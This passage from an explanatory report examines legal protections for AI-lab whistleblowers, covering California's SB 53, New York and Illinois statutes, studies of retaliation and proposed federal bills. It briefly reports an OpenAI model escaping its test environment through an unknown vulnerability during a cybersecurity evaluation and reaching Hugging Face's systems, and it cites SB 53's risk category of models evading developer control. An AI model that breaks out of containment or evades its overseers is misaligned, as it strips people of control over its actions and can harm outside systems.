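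The compensation is usually worse, however. Contract damages rarely cover emotional distress or punish the employer. Courts more commonly allow back pay, but some award only a token amount, reasoning that the company could lawfully have fired an at-will employee the next day. Moberly cites a study of 326 California cases from the 1980s in which the average award was $193,898 for breach of contract and $579,974 for retaliatory dismissal. The figures are old and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a gap of that size could easily determine whether a lawyer takes a case.

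### Public policy and deceptive statements

Employees can win larger awards when a dismissal violates fundamental public policy. The California Supreme Court lets them treat such a dismissal as a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. According to Advocate Magazine's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy*, the policy must appear in a constitution, statute or regulation, benefit the public, be well established when the dismissal happens, and be substantial and fundamental.

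Richard Green, an aircraft-parts inspector, was in a position fairly close to that of an AI safety tester. Green said that his employer, Ralee Engineering, was shipping parts to Boeing even after they had failed inspection. He complained to managers and the company president, but never to the government. In 1991 Ralee closed the night shift and dismissed him, while keeping some less experienced inspectors. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed his lawsuit to proceed because federal aviation regulations expressed a public policy in favour of safe aircraft.

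AI testers have far fewer safety regulations to rely on. The court in Green's case also repeated that this kind of claim is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". If a developer fires a tester for reporting a breach of its own safety framework, the tester needs a law that makes the breach a matter of public policy. A law that makes a voluntary safety commitment mandatory may therefore also help people who report breaches of it.

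A lawsuit against xAI may show how well existing California law protects AI employees who raise safety concerns. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that the company fired him after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he says he was fired in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to xAI's leaders. LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination* reports that he is relying on the state's Labor Code, public policy, common law and Unfair Competition Law. He seeks damages and the return of his forfeited equity. The case mainly tests older protections because SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect only in January 2026.

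Employees might also sue a company for deceiving them about its policy. To win a fraud claim, they would generally have to prove that the company never intended to keep its promise, which is much harder than proving it broke the promise. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over deceptive business practices if they have lost money or property, but courts can order only restitution or a change in conduct, not ordinary damages.

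Others can also sue over deception, but even successful claims bring the whistleblower little direct benefit and do not restore anyone's job. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affected the value of their investment. Shareholders often lose when the statement comes from an ethics code, because judges tend to regard such codes as aspirations.

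### How a company can change its policy

A promise that an employee can enforce this year may not be enforceable next year. In 1986, the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that they would have job security unless a change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991, it announced that it would end this policy in April 1992. A group of managers sued, and the company chose not to offer evidence that any such change had occurred.

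In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three for Pacific Bell, holding that an employer may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. Employees who stay in their jobs accept the new terms. Most other states that had considered the issue took the same view, though a minority, including Arizona, required employees to agree to the change.

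On this reasoning, an AI developer in California could probably stop protecting safety reports if it announced the change six months ahead. Someone who had reported a problem before the announcement would have a good argument that the old promise still applied to that report, but *Asmus* concerned job security and did not decide this point.

### The case for a mandate

Bullock and Arnold, LawAI, and the National Whistleblower Center (an American advocacy group) all want legislation. One reason is that a company is most likely to regret its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, for instance if a report threatens a major launch. A developer cannot repeal a statute, and a statute can also override the developer's contracts. SB 53, for example, prohibits large developers from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents protected disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's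 *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Another reason is that companies judge complaints about themselves. Moberly points out that listed companies must give employees a way to report problems to the board, but nobody monitors whether it works. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec calls the result "cosmetic compliance", a system that looks impressive on paper but changes little. AIWI advises that before reporting anything, workers find out how independent a company's whistleblowing staff are from management and the legal department. Under a statute, an outside judge or jury can decide whether a dismissal was retaliation, although this does not guarantee that anyone will investigate the danger the worker reported.

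Statutes can also offer little protection in practice. Moberly studied 491 early claims under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that OSHA, which investigates them, sided with the whistleblower in only 3.6% of completed investigations. Some of these claims were surely weak. But administrative judges dismissed more than a third of the cases they heard because employees had missed the deadline, then only 90 days, regardless of whether the employer had retaliated. Congress has since doubled the deadline. Legislators who want to protect AI workers need to get such details right, because a broad definition of whistleblowing is of little use to employees who miss the filing deadline.

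Supporters also argue that a threatened lawsuit can silence people even if it would fail. LawAI notes that a company may write a very broad NDA out of caution, without particularly wanting to silence whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold therefore want an explicit federal rule that companies cannot use contracts to remove whistleblower rights. Even if judges would reach the same conclusion without the rule, employees could read it before deciding whether to speak. A manager who knows that firing a whistleblower could lead to a federal lawsuit also has a reason to hesitate, even if the company would probably win.

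Finally, a company's promises bind only that company. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, and its staff are not protected by OpenAI's or Anthropic's promises. A company that encourages reporting may even look worse than its rivals because its problems are more likely to become public. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* makes the National Whistleblower Center's case for uniform federal protection. It compares AI staff with nuclear and aviation workers, who already have clear statutory rights.

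Stock exchange rules are a partial alternative to a law. Since 2003, the main American exchanges have required listed companies to publish ethics codes that protect whistleblowers. In Moberly's preliminary sample of 30 codes from New York Stock Exchange companies, all covered every employee and 90% protected people who reported violations of the code itself. This protection is much broader than most statutes provide, but it does not help staff at privately held developers. The exchange also allows companies to preserve at-will employment. Moberly proposed delisting companies that weaken their promises with disclaimers, which would make the codes more reliable without a new whistleblower statute.

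### The case against a mandate

AI whistleblower legislation faces little organised opposition. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, they had seen no substantial resistance from industry to the proposed federal law. They report that the technology investor Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, both usually wary of regulation, reacted favourably to bills such as SB 53. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led an effort to block state AI laws, sponsored the House version of the federal bill. Even so, Congress has not passed the bill, which was introduced in May 2025. Many of the objections below come from company executives' general worries, or from supporters of legislation considering how it could go wrong.

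Existing law is arguably sufficient for an employee in California who reports a crime. LawAI, which supports new legislation, considers the state's general whistleblower statute quite strong, and the statute now protects internal reports of lawbreaking, such as Green's, as well as reports to the government. The argument for relying on existing law is much weaker for someone who warns of a lawful danger or works in a state with poor protection. If Kim wins his case, existing law will look somewhat better.

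Rules written early might also protect too many disclosures or too few, and LawAI worries about both. If a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, under the cover of whistleblowing. Publicising dangerous capabilities could also help attackers. But LawAI also criticised an early version of SB 53 as too narrow. That version listed only certain routes to catastrophe, and would probably not have protected an employee who warned that a model could help terrorists use conventional explosives.

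These are good reasons to draft carefully, but waiting also has risks. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that launched in 1999, when it was unclear whether such services were legal. By the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology. AI changes faster than that, so employees may need protection before anyone knows which practices are illegal. A general standard such as "substantial and specific danger" should stay useful longer than a list of particular threats, although employees would be less sure how a court would rule.

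Transformer reports that executives fear their companies could become unmanageable, or that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Managers who expect their words to reach a regulator might also write less down and invite fewer people to meetings. This could harm safety research, where people need to speculate freely about what might go wrong. It is unclear how much managers would do this.

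On the other hand, many employees already keep quiet. Moberly cites a 2007 survey in which 36% gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not reporting misconduct they had seen. Better protection might make managers more guarded and their staff more open, and the second effect could easily be larger. But the most common reason for silence in the survey was that employees thought nobody would fix the problem, which a ban on retaliation does not solve.

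Companies can often fix problems faster than a regulator, which is the best practical argument for relying on them. An engineer may be able to correct a faulty safeguard in an afternoon, while an agency could take weeks to understand it. This is a reason to report internally first rather than to do without a law, since a statute can protect people who report internally. Nobody may need to go further if the company fixes the problem, but its ability to act quickly helps little if it dismisses the engineer instead.

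### What studies of whistleblowers show

Evidence from other industries can help show how serious retaliation is and whether protection makes a difference. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, the paper uses interviews, news reports and academic sources to record 58 pieces of information about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards. It gives ranges where some facts are unknown.

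Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Their employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This fits the view that companies often get the first chance to fix a problem, though it also suggests they did not take it in these cases.

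These figures support limited conclusions because the sample contains only well-known cases in which the report eventually succeeded. It leaves out people whose reports failed and people who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. Without them, the sample cannot show what makes someone come forward or whether stronger protection would have changed anyone's decision. It also cannot show how often ordinary whistleblowers suffer retaliation, especially since harsh treatment may have helped make some cases famous. Even a representative sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the retaliation figure.

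Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided some of these problems by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC did. In an earlier version of the study, which Moberly cites, employee whistleblowers reported retaliation in 82% of cases. The researchers could not include frauds that nobody discovered, so they too could say little about employees who stayed silent.

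*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence that retaliation deters people from reporting. It examines increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but do not change whistleblower law or reward reporting. Workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA after benefits rose, which suggests that some had kept quiet because they could not afford to be fired.

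A right to sue may not have the same effect. Unemployment benefits arrive within weeks, while a retaliation case can take years and may fail. Ordinary unemployment benefits would also be tiny compared with the equity AI researchers might lose. The study's findings are more encouraging for measures that reduce the immediate losses people face for speaking up, such as quickly reinstating those whose visas depend on their jobs or preventing companies from cancelling equity.

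### Protection and cash rewards

Some American programmes pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their information. Bullock and Arnold report that it awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each. Most people who contact the SEC receive nothing. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. Many of those awards were probably for tips from earlier years, so the two numbers do not give an exact success rate.

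The SEC's totals show that insiders have provided valuable information, but not whether the rewards led them to do so. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced the rewards together with new protection from retaliation, and some whistleblowers would presumably have come forward without either.

Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are especially relevant in health care, where the government is a major customer. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where the rewards were not available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that they matter.

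Experiments also show that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a 2023 review by Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. Results are mixed on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. In the 30 case studies, at least 87% of whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive and 27% a financial one. The 27% figure is a poor guide to what rewards could achieve, because only four people used a legal process that might have paid them.

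Rewards may also have side effects that protection alone does not. Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reports experts' concerns that the Justice Department's payments for tips about criminal fraud may lead companies to rush their internal investigations to reach the government before a whistleblower does, and that this could backfire. An AI developer in the same position might report a suspected problem before its engineers had worked out what was wrong.

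Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, possibly at a higher percentage than the SEC pays, because people at leading developers may give up very lucrative careers. They suggest that auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing might not need the same rewards. They also warn that starting with very generous payments could make companies more hostile to later regulation, so introducing rewards gradually might work better.

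To replace the nearly $2 million of equity that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI, a whistleblower receiving 30% of a penalty would need the government to collect about $6.7 million. At 10%, it would need to collect $20 million. Few people would count on such an award when deciding whether to risk their job, particularly if they did not know whether the government would bring a case.

AI employees who discover fraud may already qualify for a reward. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* lists the Justice Department's programme for corporate fraud and the False Claims Act among the possible sources. But rewards based on penalties do not help a tester who warns that a model is dangerous when the company has broken no law, because there is no penalty to share. A law against retaliation could still protect that tester's job.

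## What California, New York and Illinois protect

Federal law may not protect a tester who warns that a private company's model is dangerous but lawful, so protection can depend on the state where the tester works. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced AI. For whistleblowers, the most important difference between the states is how easily an employee can report a danger when nobody has broken the law.

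### California's general whistleblower law

California's Labor Code section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employers also may not punish an employee for refusing to break the law, or because they suspect the employee might report a violation.

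The statute suits safety testers quite well in some respects. It expressly covers "duty speech" (reports made as part of someone's job), which American states do not consistently protect. It also bars employers from punishing someone for a relative's report, which is useful in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI.

As under many federal statutes, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the employer to justify its decision. Justice Kruger (2022), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, confirmed that judges must use this test. Some had been using an older one, which required the employee to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

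However, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law. It also lets employers act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

### What SB 53 adds

California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), helps whistleblowers partly by creating more violations for them to report. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

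Any employee can report a breach of these duties under section 1102.5. Someone who reports that a large developer breached its safety framework is therefore reporting a violation of state law, rather than a breach of the kind of internal policy that employees could not enforce under *Green v. Ralee*.

SB 53 gives a smaller group, called covered employees, an additional right to report dangers that involve no violation. They must have reasonable cause to believe that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

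- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Lost share value does not count towards the $1 billion. This does not stop a whistleblower from claiming equity that a company took away in retaliation, although the law does not mention such equity.

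Under California's law, an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can warn about a catastrophe before anyone gets hurt, and needs reasonable cause for the belief rather than proof. Some critics have described the law as narrower than it is. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that the bill generally protects employees only once a safety problem has caused injury or death, with an exception for predicted catastrophes. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) raises a similar objection. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but this list mainly determines which employees are covered and does not limit what they may report.

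### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that this definition could be read broadly or narrowly. Because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, a broad reading might include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might include only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks.

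The law almost certainly covers a specialist who tests a model for biological weapons capability, but it may not cover an engineer who discovers the same capability while trying to make the model better at chemistry, even if the evidence is just as good. The engineer could still report a violation of law, but would have to identify the law that was broken. The law does not cover contractors and outside evaluators because they do not qualify as employees.

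The restriction favours people who assess these risks for a living, whose reports are more likely to be informed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies feared wider protection would lead to more abuse. But the definition is a poor way to prevent abuse because it depends on someone's responsibilities rather than the quality of their evidence. Employees who cannot tell whether they are covered may also keep quiet, even if a court would have ruled in their favour.

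### A high threshold for danger

The definition of catastrophic risk creates further uncertainty because it includes a casualty threshold. A covered employee may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but be unable to estimate whether it would injure 40 people or 400. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold unprecedented and worries that it will discourage reports. The reasonable cause standard should allow for some error in these estimates. New York's law has no casualty threshold.

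The single-incident rule could exclude large harms that happen gradually. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate places over several months, a company could argue that no single incident killed enough people. The rule about human oversight is at least as restrictive. An attack on a hospital network may qualify if the model acts autonomously, but it may not if the model follows a criminal's detailed instructions, regardless of how many patients die.

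A catastrophic risk that meets the $1 billion alternative must also create a danger to public health or safety, so a theft that cost banks billions without endangering anybody might not be enough.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to vagueness for a different reason. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that companies needed a clear line. They thought existing law was sufficient and said that Sarbanes-Oxley protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In fact, it protects such reports only if they also concern one of the kinds of fraud or securities violation it lists. The groups were right that SB 53's wording is subjective, but a numerical threshold has not made it much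 more predictable.

### Where reports can go

A covered employee can report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It is unclear whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Luskin also questions whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this should make little difference because the federal attorney general is a federal authority.

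SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public, even when danger is imminent or an employee's earlier warning has led to no action. This reduces the risk that someone will publish trade secrets or instructions that help an attacker. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but the report is exempt from public-records requests.

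LawAI also objects that SB 53 does not require the attorney general to keep reports confidential. Covered employees can, however, call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and a separate state law requires officials to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report violations of SB 53 and dangers anonymously inside the company. Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of the investigation and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it need not share a report with anyone accused in it.

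SB 53 improves on voluntary policies by requiring a large developer to share every qualifying report with its directors, though it does not require them to act on it. OpenAI's published policy leaves its compliance team to consider whether a safety concern should go to the board.

The law also does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company could run the channel through its legal department, as OpenAI once did. It does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, which might be easy if only a dozen people knew the reported test result.

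Employees who turn out to be wrong may also be unprotected, because SB 53 lets them use the internal channel with a good-faith belief but requires reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them. Employees should keep a record of the evidence behind their concern, even when the company promises anonymity.

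Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing at least once a year. SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent these employees from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5.

### What a dismissed employee can win

SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as section 1102.5 and lets courts award legal fees to employees who win. Its best remedy may be a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case is undecided. To get one, the employee must show reasonable cause to believe the employer violated the law. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation might discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order.

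A quick court order could especially help a researcher whose visa depends on their job, but the researcher would still have to find a lawyer and get to court in time.

Compensation is less clear. Luskin notes that SB 53 does not explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and does not invalidate arbitration agreements. Employees can still use other state remedies. SB 53 may even strengthen a claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, because California has now written its interest in hearing about these dangers into law, though a court would have to accept that argument.

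The penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. By contrast, a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 adds no separate penalty for retaliation, and the $10,000 penalty applies only to violations of section 1102.5, so it is uncertain whether an employee who reported a danger but not a violation of law could receive it.

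A lawsuit that costs the company money and exposes its internal messages is probably a better deterrent than the penalty. But employees need to be able to sue for themselves, because it is not obvious which agency would act for them. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) warned that the bill did not clearly specify who would enforce the whistleblower provisions. California's Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside experts, who would also review incidents and enforce the rest of the law.

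Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI may test section 1102.5 and other older protections, but not SB 53. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports every year. These totals should show whether people use the new right, but not how many stayed silent because they were unsure whether it covered them.

### How the protection became narrower

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that also contained whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

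*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports of more than lawbreaking. Its example, which the Assembly committee quotes, was a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy. The report was less definite about contractors. It said that including them could improve accountability but would also cost more, because developers might need new reporting channels and legal arrangements. The Public Press describes this as a recommendation to protect contractors, which seems too strong.

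Early versions of SB 53 let any employee report a danger. Some of the main changes appear below.

| | April 2025 version | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who can report a danger | All | All | Covered employees |
| Number killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Harm over time | No single-incident rule | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
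| Cyberattacks | Any that meet the harm threshold | Attacks the model conducts or assists | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |

According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version of SB 53 would also have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that assess catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the September 2 version still covered any employee. Three days later, amendments introduced the term "covered employee" and removed contractors. The changes were large enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to committee for another hearing, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

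It is hard to find out who asked for each change. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. Gandhi said companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and keep whistleblowers from drawing them into public or private disputes.

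The concessions may have helped the bill become law. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7, Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047. But the Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still wanted changes after the September amendments. It is therefore hard to know whether the bill could have passed with protection for all employees.

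Lawmakers kept the most important idea, protecting some warnings about dangers that break no law, and halved the casualty threshold. The final bill was better than the original for a safety specialist worried about a single disaster that might kill 60 people, but worse for most other employees.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model does not have to be finished or released. Anthropic could therefore qualify even though it said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer operations.

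The total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change how an existing model behaves, so a figure for the original training run alone could be too low. A frontier developer that later releases smaller models still meets the definition.

SB 53 requires public reports for new frontier models, which are those above the computing-power threshold, and its ban on misleading risk statements also concerns frontier models. But the whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk using the broader term "foundation model", which has no minimum computing power. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, but might have no SB 53 violation to report if they think the company has misled the public about that model.

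Anthropic treats itself as covered by SB 53. In a letter supporting the bill, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said it would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The company published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. In January 2026, however, the Institute for Law & AI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Anthropic could meet the definition without appearing on that list, because outsiders often do not know how much computing power a company has used.

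If a company fired someone and then disputed that the law covered it, a court would need to examine the company's training records. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. If they could, an employee could check before deciding whether to speak up, instead of finding out during a lawsuit.

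### New York

New York's Labor Law section 740 protects employees who report an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before 2022, protection required an actual violation that also created such a danger. The law does not require the danger to match a list of catastrophic scenarios.

New York's law covers current and former employees, whether or not reporting problems is part of their job, and some independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to journalists. Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators, prosecutors and the police. A New York employee therefore has more options than a covered employee reporting a danger under SB 53.

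Before going outside the company, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This step is not required if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and will not correct it. Other exceptions cover physical harm and danger to children. An AI researcher who skips the internal report should be able to explain which exception applies.

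New York's law is also clearer about remedies. An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial. A court can order reinstatement, or compensation for future earnings instead, as well as payment of lost wages, benefits and legal fees. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. An employee who brings a claim with no basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

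The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law, relies on these existing protections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that New York's legislature first passed included whistleblower provisions for employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul later proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with language from SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's sponsors kept stronger accountability and liability provisions in the final agreement, and that New York would use section 740 to protect AI employees.

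This was probably a good result for whistleblowers. New York law already protects all employees who warn of substantial and specific dangers, so SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee would have added little. The RAISE Act still helps because, once its safety and incident-reporting duties are in force, employees can also report violations of them.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to submit reports. The attorney general's office is a public body, so workers who respond can qualify for protection under section 740. But the request did not change the statute, so a worker who goes to the attorney general without first telling a supervisor could lose protection against retaliation for that disclosure unless an exception applies.

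### Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in January 2027, includes whistleblower protections for employees and audit rules for developers. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects some employee warnings about danger, even when nobody has broken the law.

Since January 2025, that older Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct violates a state or federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, or to a supervisor, principal officer or board member. The danger does not have to involve 50 casualties or arise from a single incident. Employees who win can receive reinstatement, back pay with interest and other remedies. The attorney general can also bring a case.

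The new AI law therefore needs to add less protection than SB 53 did in California. It will also give employees more to report, because breaching its safety duties will violate state law. Someone planning to make a report in 2027 would do best to check whether it qualifies under both Acts, in case a condition in one excludes it.

### The tester in each state

In Bullock and Arnold's example, a company released a model with weak safeguards and misdescribed the test results. A tester warned a government agency that the model could carry out cyberattacks, which the tester expected to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage.

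In California, a tester at a frontier developer would probably be a covered employee if the job included assessing the model's potential for catastrophic cyberattacks. If the expected damage from an attack were far below $1 billion, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that a single attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, perhaps by cutting power to hospitals, to be protected. Even that might not be enough if a human attacker would be directing the model.

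The company's false statements give the tester a better case under section 1102.5. If the company is a large frontier developer, the statements might violate SB 53's ban on misleading claims about compliance with a safety framework. Ignoring the test result could also be a violation if the framework required stronger safeguards before release. The tester might reasonably believe that the statements broke consumer-protection law as well. A report of any of these violations to a government agency would qualify for protection. The tester would have a much weaker claim if the company had followed its framework and released the model without describing the tests.

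The same tester in New York could rely on the danger itself. The test results make it specific, and an attack on critical infrastructure would be serious even if it hurt fewer than 50 people. The tester would normally have to tell a supervisor before going to the agency, but might not need to if the supervisor had already seen the results and decided to release the model anyway. The company could argue that the danger was too speculative because someone else would have to misuse the model, but a test in which the model completed an attack would be strong evidence against that.

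In Illinois, the tester could also report the danger to a government agency under the general Whistleblower Act if the tester believed in good faith that it was substantial and specific. The Act does not require telling a supervisor first, so a tester who expected managers to hide the results could go directly to the agency without later having to prove that an exception applied, as a tester in New York might.

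## Federal protections proposed in the United States

A tester who warns of a danger that breaks no law has better protection in New York than in California, and may have none in many other states. Two proposals in Congress would create federal protections for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act deals only with whistleblowing and would cover warnings about dangers that break no law. The Great American AI Act is a broader draft that would regulate frontier developers generally. Its whistleblower protections are weaker, and it would suspend some state AI laws for three years.

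### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead the House version.

The U.S. Senate bill would forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be any breach of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether the threat is to national security or to the public's health or safety. Workers would be protected if they reasonably believed that what they reported had happened.

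Sayidali and colleagues use a recent incident to show why the danger standard matters. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Current law might not have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because the employee might have been unable to name a law that the test would break. Under the bill, the employee would only need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI was not dealing with it properly.

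However, the bill protects reports that a company failed to respond to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. If a tester tells a manager about an alarming result on the day it appears, the company has not yet failed to respond. It could therefore argue that the report was not protected, even though the law is meant to encourage early warnings. A court might well read the bill more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger too.

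Under the bill, an AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise, even if no one has yet done so. A lapse that exposed an older model might not qualify, even if the model was still dangerous. The bill might cover a report like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign espionage. But he shared the memo with board members. The bill requires colleagues who receive reports to be "working for the employer", and it is uncertain whether outside directors meet that requirement. The bill would not have protected him for sending a different document to three outside researchers.

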